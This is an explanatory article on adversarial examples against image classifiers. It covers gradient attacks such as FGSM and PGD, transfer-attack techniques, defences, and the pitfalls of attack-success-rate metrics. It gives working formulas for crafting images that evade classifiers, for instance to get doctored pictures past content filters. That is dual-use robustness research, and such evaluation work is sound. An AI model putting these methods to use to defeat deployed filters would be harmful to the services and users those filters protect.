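# Attack success rates as a measure of how robust image classifiers are

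## What does it mean to attack an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "washer" or "airplane". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, and their developers judge them first by accuracy, the share of test pictures they label correctly. Even a very accurate network can mislabel a picture of a washer after someone alters it, sometimes too faintly for a person to see. An adversarial example is an image changed slightly and deliberately so that a classifier mislabels it, and an attack is a procedure that tries to make such images. The attack success rate is the share of the altered images that the classifier gets wrong. Researchers use it to rank attacks and defences and to argue that a model is or is not robust.

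Researchers fooled simple spam filters with altered inputs as early as 2004, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute. In 2013 two groups independently discovered that they could also use the gradient, a standard tool for training neural networks, to find inputs that the networks misclassify.

### The loss and its gradient

A network takes a colour image as a long list of numbers. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software often divides it by 255 before passing it to the network. We write $x$ for this list and $y$ for the correct label. The network computes a probability for each possible class, using coefficients learned in training, called parameters. Its prediction, $f(x)$, is the class with the highest probability.

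A loss function grades that output. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class:

$$L(x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01, it is about 4.6. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss over many images. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss.

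The attacker can use the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, written $\nabla_x L(x, y)$, to work out how to change the image. The gradient has one entry for each pixel value. A positive entry means that raising that value slightly would raise the loss, and a negative entry means that lowering it slightly would. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all 150,528 entries in a single backward pass through the network.

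Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why changes nobody can see have such a large effect. The model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker moves each of $n$ values by a small amount $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every change then pushes the total the same way, so the total moves by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. For 150,528 values and a change of 4/255 in each, that is about 2,400 times $m$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically move the total by only about 6 times $m$ if the weights are similar in size. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that common designs behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.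 Their main evidence was that an attack built on this assumption, which takes little computation, worked on many models.

### The perturbation budget

An attacker with no limits could simply paste in a different picture, so researchers impose one. Most often they cap the largest change to any single value:

$$\|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $x^{adv}$ is the altered image, and the double bars with the infinity sign (the $\ell_\infty$ or max norm) mean the largest difference between the two images at any position. The cap $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Papers write it as a fraction of 255, so the numerator is the number of grey levels, the steps on each colour channel's 0-to-255 scale.

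| Budget $\epsilon$ | Largest change to a value | Share of the full scale | A value of 120 may end between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4 levels | 1.6% | 116 and 124 |
| 8/255 | 8 levels | 3.1% | 112 and 128 |
| 16/255 | 16 levels | 6.3% | 104 and 136 |

The budget limits how far an attack may move each value, but the attack can change every value. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, first compared attacks at budgets from 2 to 128 levels. Afterwards they used 16 or fewer, partly because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, describe the same limit, written as 16/255, as the common setting for attacks on unseen models, and argue for 4/255 as a stricter one.

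Real attackers don't have to respect such a cap. A spammer wants the picture to get through and doesn't care if a pixel changes by 17 levels. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the max-norm rule matches real threats poorly, but defend it because it is exact enough to test against. They reason that a model that resists small pixel changes may still be vulnerable to other attacks, but one that fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker.

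### Untargeted and targeted attacks

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, so that $f(x^{adv}) \ne y$. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the wrong label $y^*$ that the attacker chose beforehand, so that $f(x^{adv}) = y^*$.

The difference between targeted and untargeted attacks is large on ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most of this research, because many of its thousand classes are similar. An untargeted attack can succeed by getting one breed of sled dog labelled as another. Kurakin and his co-authors found such mistakes uninteresting and aimed instead for the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, which tends to produce errors like labelling a dog as an airplane. In some applications only one direction of error matters, as when a malware writer wants a detector to label a malicious program harmless.

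### Three attacks that follow the gradient

The simplest attack in wide use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced. It takes one step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or, if the entry is zero, 0. Every value in the image with a nonzero gradient entry then moves by the whole budget in the direction that raises the loss. With a budget of 16/255, a red value of 120 becomes 136 if its gradient entry is positive and 104 if it is negative, whatever the entry's size. If the loss were linear around $x$, no other change within the budget could raise it more. The loss is not linear, and according to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to produce the best possible result.

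The iterative version, I-FGSM, which some papers call the basic iterative method, takes many small steps and computes a fresh gradient after each:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\Big( x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\big) \Big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ moves any value that is more than $\epsilon$ from the original, or outside the range from black to full brightness, to the nearest permitted value. Kurakin and his co-authors, who introduced the method, changed each value by one grey level per step and took 20 steps for a budget of 16. For a targeted attack, the formula uses $y^*$ in place of $y$ and a minus sign in place of the plus, because the attacker wants a low loss for the chosen class.

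Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the same update from a different starting point:

$$x_0 = x + u$$

where $u$ is random noise, with every entry between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. This is the attack that most papers mean by projected gradient descent (PGD). The name misleads a little, because I-FGSM projects too; only the random start sets PGD apart. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained their network against seven steps of 2 levels each, with a budget of 8. They also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of a few images, and the losses it reached were all much alike. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. PGD became a standard yardstick, though their evidence does not exclude rare, much worse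 images that gradient steps seldom reach.

### What the attacker knows

All three formulas need the gradient, so the attacker must have some network's parameters. Whether that network is the one under attack matters a great deal.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target's architecture and parameters and computes gradients on the target itself. Few outsiders have this access unless the operator uses a model that anyone can download. The setting mostly represents a worst case, which developers use to test how badly a model can fail. Carlini and colleagues make it the default for judging defences, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its design becomes public.

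In a query attack, the attacker doesn't need to know the model's parameters. They send images to the target, read the answers and adjust the next image accordingly. Anyone with an account at a cloud image-recognition service has this kind of access. Some services return a score for each class, while others return only the label, which gives the attacker less information. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST, but an operator can notice a long run of odd, nearly identical images.

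In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on their own model, the source model, and submits them to a different one, the target model, hoping they fool it too. The attacker sends the target no trial images. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2023) that the target's operator therefore has no suspicious queries to flag. Definitions vary, with NIST including attackers who trained their source model on the target's answers, whereas Wang, Zheng and their co-authors forbid any feedback from the target and allow only one source model. A spammer with one chance to get a doctored picture past a social network's filter is close to the strict version. In a similar attack, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed an altered photograph of a washer, and a phone's image-recognition app misread the print, although they had built the attack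 without access to the app's model.

An attack's success rate can differ greatly between the white-box and transfer settings. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests many attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style images with a budget of 16/255. The attack images were usually made on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters. One of the targets was a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into patches and compares them with one another. FGSM images made on the ResNet-50 fooled it 49.2% of the time and the ViT 11.9% of the time. Ten steps of I-FGSM raised the rate on the ResNet-50 to 99.6% but lowered the rate on the ViT to 7.5%. Researchers now try to design attacks that transfer better.

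Attackers outside the laboratory may use simpler methods. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, and identified 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none of them seemed to have used an optimisation method.

### Kinds of defence

An undefended model is trained without any measures against adversarial examples. In adversarial training, developers generate adversarial examples as the network learns and train it to label them correctly. This takes a lot of computing and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

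Other defences change the image before it reaches the classifier, rather than changing how the classifier is trained. Input preprocessing tries to remove the perturbation with a standard operation that takes little compute, such as JPEG compression or storing each value with fewer bits. Purification cleans the image with a filter or a generative model (one that has learned to produce natural-looking pictures). The two categories overlap. Zhao and colleagues list them separately, while Wang, Zheng and their co-authors count JPEG compression as purification.

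Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent label. For some images, this gives a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the label. The guarantee usually measures size by the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so it does not translate directly into a max-norm limit such as 8/255.

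### Why researchers count successes

Ordinary testing says little about robustness. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion: a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing it, whereas an adversary goes looking for the failure. What researchers would like to know is the worst that can happen within the budget, which the same paper writes as an average over images of the highest loss that any permitted change can cause:

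$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x', y)\Big]$$

The definition is exact, but researchers usually can't compute the maximum for networks of realistic size. Even with a limit of 4/255, each of the 150,528 values in an image can take up to nine levels, and the number of permitted images has more than 143,000 digits. So they run an attack instead and count how often it works.

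A successful attack shows that a damaging image exists, but when an attack fails, a better one might still find such an image. For example, the same adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues labelled 56.1% of images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

Counting how often attacks succeed gives a common scale for comparing them. For a 2017 competition, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, collected attacks and defences from independent teams, ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 images that the teams had never seen, and ranked the attacks by how often they fooled a defence. The defences scored a point for each image they still labelled correctly. Counting requires only the target's predicted label, so it works for a plain network, a classifier with a purifier in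 front of it, and a commercial service such as Google Cloud Vision, which Zhao and colleagues included among their targets.

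## How can an attack succeed on a model it has never seen?

The source and target models have different parameters and often different architectures, so it is not obvious why a change that fools one should fool the other. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), Demontis, Melis and colleagues worked out an answer by treating the target's loss as linear near the original image.

### A linear estimate of transfer

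Let $L_t$ be the target's loss, $g_t$ its gradient at the original image, and $g_s$ the source's gradient at the same image. For a small change $\delta$,

$$L_t(x+\delta) \approx L_t(x) + \delta \cdot g_t$$

The dot means that each pixel's change multiplies the matching entry of the gradient, and the products add up. An attacker with white-box access takes the FGSM step $\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_t)$. Every product is then positive, and the loss rises by $\epsilon\|g_t\|_1$, which is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries. A transfer attacker has only $g_s$ and takes the step $\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_s)$. The target's loss then rises by about

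$$\epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_s) \cdot g_t$$

which can never exceed the white-box figure. Here is the calculation for an image of three pixels:

| Pixel | Source gradient | Change to the pixel | Target gradient | Effect on the target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | $+\epsilon$ | 0.4 | $+0.4\epsilon$ |
| 2 | −0.2 | $-\epsilon$ | 0.3 | $-0.3\epsilon$ |
| 3 | 0.1 | $+\epsilon$ | 0.2 | $+0.2\epsilon$ |
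| Total | | | | $+0.3\epsilon$ |

A white-box step would raise all three pixels and add $0.9\epsilon$, three times as much as the transfer step. The difference comes from pixel 2, where the source and target gradients have opposite signs. The source's gradient there is fairly small, but the attack still moves the pixel by the full budget because it uses only the gradient's sign.

The damage the step does therefore depends on the size of the target's gradient and on alignment, meaning how far the two gradients agree in sign, especially at the pixels that matter most to the target. If every entry of $g_t$ were twice as large, the transfer step would add $0.6\epsilon$ even with the same source model.

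Alignment doesn't have to be strong, because an image has so many pixels. If a transfer step has only a tenth of the white-box effect, then with a budget of 16/255 it still raises the loss as much, in this approximation, as a white-box step with a budget of 1.6/255. This fits what Zhao and colleagues observed, that transfer attacks normally need larger perturbations than white-box attacks.

When the budget limits the $\ell_2$ norm, the ratio of the transfer effect to the white-box effect equals the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For the three pixels it is 0.54, higher than a third because an $\ell_2$ step moves pixel 2 less than pixel 1. Most papers report alignment as this cosine, even when their attacks use the max norm.

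### Evidence that alignment matters

Demontis and colleagues tested their account on handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained the target models on 5,900 images and the source models on 5,900 different ones, using methods that ranged from linear classifiers to small neural networks. The better the source's gradient aligned with the target's, the closer the transfer attack came to causing as much error as a white-box attack. Simple sources worked about as well when trained on only a fifth of the data.

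The size of the target's gradient mattered too. For each training method, the researchers compared a weakly regularised model with a strongly regularised one (regularisation is a penalty in training that keeps the learned function simple). The strongly regularised model had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack. Gradient size is only a useful comparison within one training method, since the classifier with the largest gradients overall was not the easiest to fool. The main findings also held for a detector of Android malware, where an attacker could add up to 30 features to each app.

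Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, studied deep networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For each dataset, they trained one architecture in many different ways and used each version as a source for attacks on several fixed targets. The correlation between gradient similarity and attack success ranged from 0.59 to 0.92, depending on the target and the budget. They also measured smoothness, which is how little the source's gradient changes as the image changes, and found correlations of 0.41 to 0.77. Together the two measures accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in success rates. On CIFAR-10, similarity mattered most at small budgets and smoothness became more important at larger ones, as one would expect if larger changes to the image require the attack's initial direction to stay useful for longer. All the sources for a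 dataset shared an architecture, so these correlations provide little evidence about attacks that cross from a convolutional network to a transformer.

The similarities were low. The average cosine was 0.141 for an ordinary ResNet-18 source and a VGG-16 target (both convolutional networks) on CIFAR-10. But this is well above the value of about 0.02 typical of two random directions in a space with 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. PGD images from such a source still fooled the VGG-16 42.3% of the time with a budget of 4/255 and 90.6% with 16/255.

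Some theory supports the pattern. *TRS* (2021) proves a minimum for how often an attack transfers. The minimum rises as the two models' gradients become more similar, and the link is tighter for smoother models. In Zhang and colleagues' version of the proof, the minimum depends on the lowest similarity at any image, so it supports the direction of the relationship but doesn't predict a transfer rate.

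Large undefended networks with different architectures seem much less alike in how pixel values affect their loss. Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network) and two vision transformers. For each network, they mapped whether each pixel value raises the loss, lowers it or barely affects it. The cosine between the maps of undefended networks was near zero. PGD images from the ResNet-50 fooled the other three only 6.2% of the time on average, even with a budget of 16/255. The maps of adversarially trained networks were more alike.

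None of this explains why separately trained networks agree. Earlier work reviewed in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) links transfer to brittle features, patterns that help a network classify ordinary pictures but that a tiny change can destroy. On that view, attacks fail to transfer when the source and target networks rely on different brittle features. This is compatible with the gradient account, because a network's gradient depends on the features it uses.

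### Why repeated steps overfit the source

Wang, Ge and colleagues compared one FGSM step of 16/255 with ten I-FGSM steps of 1.6/255. The ten steps doubled the success rate on the ResNet-50 source but lowered it on the ViT and the six other undefended networks, for example from 54.6% to 36.5% on VGG-16. If the source's loss were perfectly linear, its gradient would never change and both attacks would produce exactly the same image. I-FGSM improves on FGSM by following the curves in the source's loss, and the other networks' losses evidently curve differently.

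Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, ran I-FGSM for 100 steps on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 8/255. They used 5,000 ImageNet pictures that all ten of their networks labelled correctly. On average, the target models still labelled 87.8% of the altered pictures correctly.

Zhao and colleagues compare poor transfer between models to overfitting, where a network learns quirks of its training data and then does badly on new data. In an attack, the image takes the place of the network's parameters. The attacker adjusts it on one source model, hoping it will also fool other models, but with enough steps the image fits that source's quirks. They found that more steps could lower transfer even for attacks designed to prevent this overfitting.

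Demontis and colleagues measured a source model's quirks by training the same kind of model on different samples of data and recording how much its loss at a given image varied. Attacks transferred less well from sources whose loss varied more. A complex network tends to have a jagged loss surface with a local peak close to the starting image, where an attack can get stuck. Retraining the network on other data can move or remove this peak. According to *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which concerns chatbots that accept images, the source-specific part of the gradient lies mostly in its high frequencies, meaning rapid changes from one pixel to the next.

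This suggests looking for flat maxima, places where the loss is high and stays high when the model changes slightly. An attack called RAP looks for them by adding a small disturbance to the image at each step and computing the gradient at the disturbed image. It chooses the disturbance to undo as much of the attack's progress as possible, so the resulting image has to work even at the worst nearby point. In Wang, Ge and colleagues' tests, RAP fooled the ViT 23.8% of the time, against 7.5% for I-FGSM.

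There is little visual evidence that flat loss peaks help attacks transfer. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) plots the loss around adversarial examples for four randomly chosen images, and the method with the flattest peaks also transferred best. Flatness alone can't be enough, since images in a flat region where the loss is low don't fool the classifier. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) describes keeping the loss high as the hard part.

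### What transfer attacks change

An iterative attack works in a loop, feeding the current image to the source model, computing a loss and its gradient, and updating the image. Zhao and colleagues sort attacks by whether they change the gradient, the input, the loss or the source model. They put trained generators, which replace the loop, in a separate category, and Wang, Ge and colleagues add another for ensembles of source models. The boundaries between categories are loose, and papers classify some methods differently. Variance tuning, for example, adjusts the gradient using an average over random points near the current image. Wang, Ge and colleagues class it as a gradient method, Zhao and colleagues as an input method, and Li and colleagues as a change to the loss and backpropagation.

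Momentum methods change the gradient. The best known, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of past gradients and steps in the direction of the total. Writing $k$ for the step number, because $t$ now stands for the target, and $L_s$ for the source's loss:

$$v_{k+1} = \mu v_k + \frac{\nabla_x L_s(x_k, y)}{\|\nabla_x L_s(x_k, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(v_{k+1})\big)$$

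The total $v$ starts at zero, and the decay factor $\mu$ sets how much earlier gradients count. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute entries keeps one steep gradient from dominating the total. Suppose that over four steps a pixel's scaled gradient is 0.3, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.1, in arbitrary units. I-FGSM moves the pixel up, down, up and down, so it ends where it began. With $\mu = 1$ the running totals are 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, so MI-FGSM moves it up four times. Researchers hope that the reversals reflect local bumps in the source model's loss and that the persistent direction is more likely to be shared by other models.

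Input transformations change the image before it reaches the source. At each step, the DI attack resizes the current image to a random size, pads it with a border back to a fixed size, and feeds the result to the source. Backpropagation runs through the padding and resizing, so the attacker still gets a gradient for the original pixels. The transformation has to leave the object recognisable. Each random resizing in effect turns the source into a slightly different classifier, and a change that works on all these variants has a better chance of working on another network.

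Related attacks use other transformations. TI shifts the image by a few pixels, SI multiplies all the pixel values by various factors, and Admix blends in a faint picture from another class. For TI, attackers usually blur a single gradient instead of averaging the gradients of many shifted copies, though Li and colleagues found that shifting the input works better. The blur also removes some of the high frequencies, where the part of the gradient specific to the source model is thought to lie. SI and Admix as first published average the gradients of several input copies at each step. Any attack in this family benefits from extra copies, so the number of copies matters when comparing them.

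Another family of attacks replaces the cross-entropy loss with a loss on the features computed by a network's intermediate layers. These features, such as responses to textures and parts of objects, are more likely to be shared between networks than the last layer, which depends heavily on how a particular model separates the classes. The simplest version pushes the intermediate features of the altered image as far as possible from those of the original. This treats all features alike, although only some of them affect the decision. FIA instead weights features by their importance for recognising the object. It makes several copies of the original image with random pixels masked out, computes the gradient with respect to a chosen layer's features for each copy, and uses the average gradient as the weights. It then changes the image to minimise the weighted sum of features.

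An attacker can also alter the source model. In networks built from residual blocks, such as ResNet-50, SGM does this without retraining the network or changing its predictions. Each block passes its input $z$ through a skip connection unchanged and adds a correction $h(z)$, so it outputs $z + h(z)$. In one dimension, backpropagation multiplies the gradient by $1 + h'(z)$ at every block. SGM uses $1 + \gamma h'(z)$ instead, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the part of the gradient that passes through the corrections of ten blocks shrinks to about a thousandth of its original size, while the part that uses only skip connections keeps its full size.

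Retraining the source can have a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks succeed more often when they are built on a source adversarially trained with a small budget. On ImageNette, with an attack budget of 16/255, this raised the success rate on VGG-16 from 61.7% to 96.5%. Larger training budgets made the source less effective again. They argue that adversarial training quickly makes the source smoother but steadily moves its gradients away from those of ordinary targets, and past a certain point the lost similarity reduces success more than the added smoothness increases it.

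Higher accuracy on new pictures does not make a model a better source either. CutMix, which trains a model on pictures with patches of other pictures pasted in, cut transfer to the CIFAR-10 VGG-16 from 42.3% to 10.8% at its strongest setting, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Demontis and colleagues recommended simple, strongly regularised sources. Zhang and colleagues agree only in part, because some of their less smooth sources beat smoother ones in nearly every comparison on CIFAR-10, but the order reversed on ImageNette.

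In an ensemble attack, the attacker averages the probabilities, raw class scores or losses of several source networks and then computes one gradient. In the three-pixel example, suppose a second source has the gradient (−0.1, 0.6, 0.2). A step based on this source alone would raise the target's loss by only $0.1\epsilon$, because the gradient has the wrong sign at pixel 1. The average of the two source gradients is (0.2, 0.2, 0.15), which is positive everywhere, so a step based on the average gains the full $0.9\epsilon$. Averaging helps here because the two sources have the wrong sign at different pixels. It would not help if they had the same errors, and Wang, Ge and colleagues found little benefit from Ghost Networks, which makes its ensemble out of randomly disturbed versions of a single network.

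An attacker can train a generator instead of running an optimization loop for each picture. In LTP, the generator is a second network that takes in a picture and outputs a perturbation, which the attacker clips to the budget. The attacker trains it on many pictures to push a fixed classifier's features for the altered picture away from its features for the original. The trained generator can then produce an adversarial example for a new picture in a single pass, without gradients. Training requires extra data, but the data need not resemble the pictures under attack. For example, the generator in another method, CDTP, can learn from paintings or cartoons and then attack ImageNet photographs.

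Wang, Ge and colleagues tested all of these from the same ResNet-50 with the same budget as I-FGSM. The ensemble also included VGG-16 and two other convolutional networks. Swin, like ViT, is a vision transformer.

| Attack | What it changes | Success on ResNet-50 | Success on ViT | Success on Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | nothing (baseline) | 99.6% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| MI-FGSM | gradient | 99.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
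| DI | input | 98.7% | 27.5% | 45.3% |
| FIA | loss | 98.0% | 12.6% | 33.1% |
| SGM | source model | 100.0% | 18.9% | 41.9% |
| Ensemble of four networks | number of sources | 99.4% | 32.2% | 65.3% |
| LTP | trained generator in place of the loop | 99.6% | 53.5% | 94.1% |

The DI, FIA, SGM and ensemble attacks all include momentum, so MI-FGSM is the fair baseline for them. FIA does better than MI-FGSM on Swin but slightly worse on the ViT. The table is not a ranking of the attack families, because the attacks use different amounts of computing and the generator learns from additional images.

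Because the families change different parts of the loop, attackers often combine them. Li and colleagues tried many combinations of input transformations and momentum on ten source models, and adding transformations usually made the attack stronger. The best combination left the target models with an average accuracy of 42.4%. Adding SI and Admix to it weakened the attack slightly, raising accuracy to 43.1% and 44.1%.

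Making an unseen model give one particular wrong answer is much harder than making it give any wrong answer, because the change that moves an image towards the chosen class on the source model must do the same on the target. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues made targeted PGD images on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255, 99.4% succeeded on the ResNet-50 and none on the other three undefended networks. Even OPS, the strongest transfer attack they tried, averaged only 11.7% on those networks. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, Zhang and colleagues' targeted PGD images from an ordinary source model fooled VGG-16 53.5% of the time with the same budget.

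## How is a success rate calculated, and what can it hide?

Over $N$ test images, the basic formula for the attack success rate (ASR) is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i^{adv}) \ne y_i\big]$$

Here $i$ numbers the images, $f$ is the target model, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Both Zhao and colleagues and Wang, Ge and colleagues use this formula, but other papers use different ones, often under the same name.

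An invented example shows how much success rates can differ. Suppose a target model labels 800 of 1,000 unaltered images correctly. Under attack, it gets 240 of those 800 wrong. It gets 10 of the other 200 right by accident and the remaining 190 wrong. The attack fools the source model on 900 images, and the target gets 410 of those wrong. The target gives the specific wrong label the attacker wanted on 20 images. The same attack fools the target on 860 images when run directly on it as a white-box attack.

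| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic success rate | (240 + 190) / 1,000 | 43% | How often is the target wrong under attack? |
| Robust accuracy | (560 + 10) / 1,000 | 57% | How often is the target right under attack? |
| Increase over clean error | 43% − 20% | 23 points | How much error does the attack add? |
| Rate on images the target first got right | 240 / 800 | 30% | How many correct answers does the attack destroy? |
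| Rate on images that fooled the source | 410 / 900 | 46% | How often does success on the source carry over? |
| Targeted success rate | 20 / 1,000 | 2% | How often does the target give the chosen label? |
| Normalised transfer rate (nTASR) | 43% / 86% | 0.5 | How close does the transfer attack come to a white-box attack? |

### The clean-error floor

Classifiers get some images wrong even when nobody attacks them, and the basic formula counts these errors as successes. Zhao and colleagues made attack images on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 and tested them on many targets. Against one target, an adversarially trained model, PGD had a success rate of 22.1%. An attack that did nothing would have had a success rate of 22.2%, because the model labelled 77.8% of the unaltered images correctly.

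The table below subtracts this floor from some of their results. The last column is based on the assumption that the target still misclassifies every image it misclassified before the attack.

| Target | Attack | Clean error | Success rate | Increase in points | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained (max norm) | PGD | 22.2% | 22.1% | −0.1 | none |
| Adversarially trained (max norm) | GAP | 22.2% | 21.7% | −0.5 | none |
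| Adversarially trained (max norm) | RFA | 22.2% | 62.0% | 39.8 | 51% |
| Adversarially trained ($\ell_2$ norm) | PGD | 23.0% | 61.2% | 38.2 | 50% |
| Undefended ViT | PGD | 5.3% | 21.2% | 15.9 | 17% |

PGD reduced the undefended ViT's correct answers by about a sixth and caused no net loss for the first adversarially trained model. Yet its success rate was slightly higher against the adversarially trained model. The only attack with a large effect on that model was RFA, which builds its images on an adversarially trained source. The other success rates ranged from 21.7% to 26.0%.

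RFA's 62.0% also overstates the share of correct answers that it destroyed. The attack added 39.8 points of error to a model that classified 77.8% of clean images correctly, so it destroyed about 51% of the correct answers if every clean error stayed an error. GAP, an attack that uses a trained generator, shows that clean errors sometimes don't. Its rate is half a point below the clean error rate, so on 5,000 images it must have corrected about 25 or more wrong answers. The 51% is therefore a minimum, because if RFA also corrected some answers, it must have destroyed more of the correct ones to reach 62.0%.

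Readers need to know a model's accuracy on unaltered images to subtract the errors it makes without any attack, and Carlini and colleagues advise researchers always to report it. Wang, Ge and colleagues' tables of gradient and input-transformation attacks leave it out. More than a dozen of those attacks, including the weakest, score between 39% and 41% against an adversarially trained model, which suggests that the model misclassifies about 39% of unaltered images. If so, OPS, the strongest attack in the two tables, had a success rate of 60.9% but made the model misclassify a little over a third of the images it had classified correctly.

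Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, report both the error without an attack and the increase for each result. In one test, they ran AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, on undefended source models with a budget of 4/255. The resulting images raised the average error of 68 undefended ImageNet models from 24.22% to 51.23%, and that of 17 defended ones from 28.34% to 29.26%. The attack looks less than twice as effective against the undefended models if we compare total errors, but 29 times as effective if we compare the increases (27.01 and 0.92 points).

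### Images the target first got right

The increase over clean error has a weakness of its own. A model with 60% accuracy can lose at most 60 points, so an attack looks weaker against a less accurate model even if it destroys the same share of correct answers. Dividing by the number of images that the target first got right solves this:

$$\frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } f(x_i^{adv}) \ne y_i\big]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i) = y_i\big]}$$

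If the success rate counts only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, an attack that does nothing scores zero against every model. But each model is then tested on its own set of images, and a poor model that gets only the easy ones right is attacked only on those.

Carlini and colleagues note that some papers ignore the correct label and count any change in the model's answer as a success. Zhao and colleagues had to do this for Google Cloud Vision, which doesn't use ImageNet's labels. Under this rule, an attack succeeds even if it corrects a wrong answer or changes "dog" to "husky" when both are true. The service's clean accuracy in their table is 100% by definition, because its original answers count as correct, and they warn against comparing its column with the others.

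### Dividing by other success rates

Some definitions of transfer require an image to fool the source model as well as the target. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, say that an adversarial example made on one model transfers if another model also misclassifies it, provided both models classified the original correctly. A rate based only on images that fooled the source is useful for studying why attacks transfer, but it can make a worse attack look better. Suppose that, on the same 1,000 images, one attack fools the source on all of them and the target on 400, while another fools the source on 300 and the target on 150 of those. The second attack has the higher rate, 50% against 40%, but an attacker would choose the first.

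Requiring the image to fool the source model also excludes real successes. In tests by Wang, Ge and colleagues, DeCoWA, an attack that warps the image before each gradient calculation, fooled its source model, ResNet-50, 92.6% of the time and VGG-16 98.7% of the time. On 1,000 images, VGG-16 must have misclassified at least 61 that ResNet-50 still labelled correctly. Zhao and colleagues consider success on the source irrelevant to transfer and leave it out of their definition.

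Wang, Zheng and colleagues divide by something else, the white-box success rate on the target:

$$\text{nTASR} = \frac{\text{success rate of images made on the source}}{\text{success rate of images made on the target itself}}$$

The rate at which adversarial images transfer to a model depends partly on how robust that model is. With a budget of 4/255, PGD images made on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ViT 8.4% of the time and an adversarially trained ConvNeXt 1.4% of the time. This sixfold gap partly reflects that the ConvNeXt is harder to fool in general, since white-box PGD succeeded on it only 14.2% of the time, against 42.0% for the ViT. Dividing each transfer rate by the white-box rate for the same model gives 0.20 for the ViT and 0.10 for the ConvNeXt, which reduces the gap to a factor of two.

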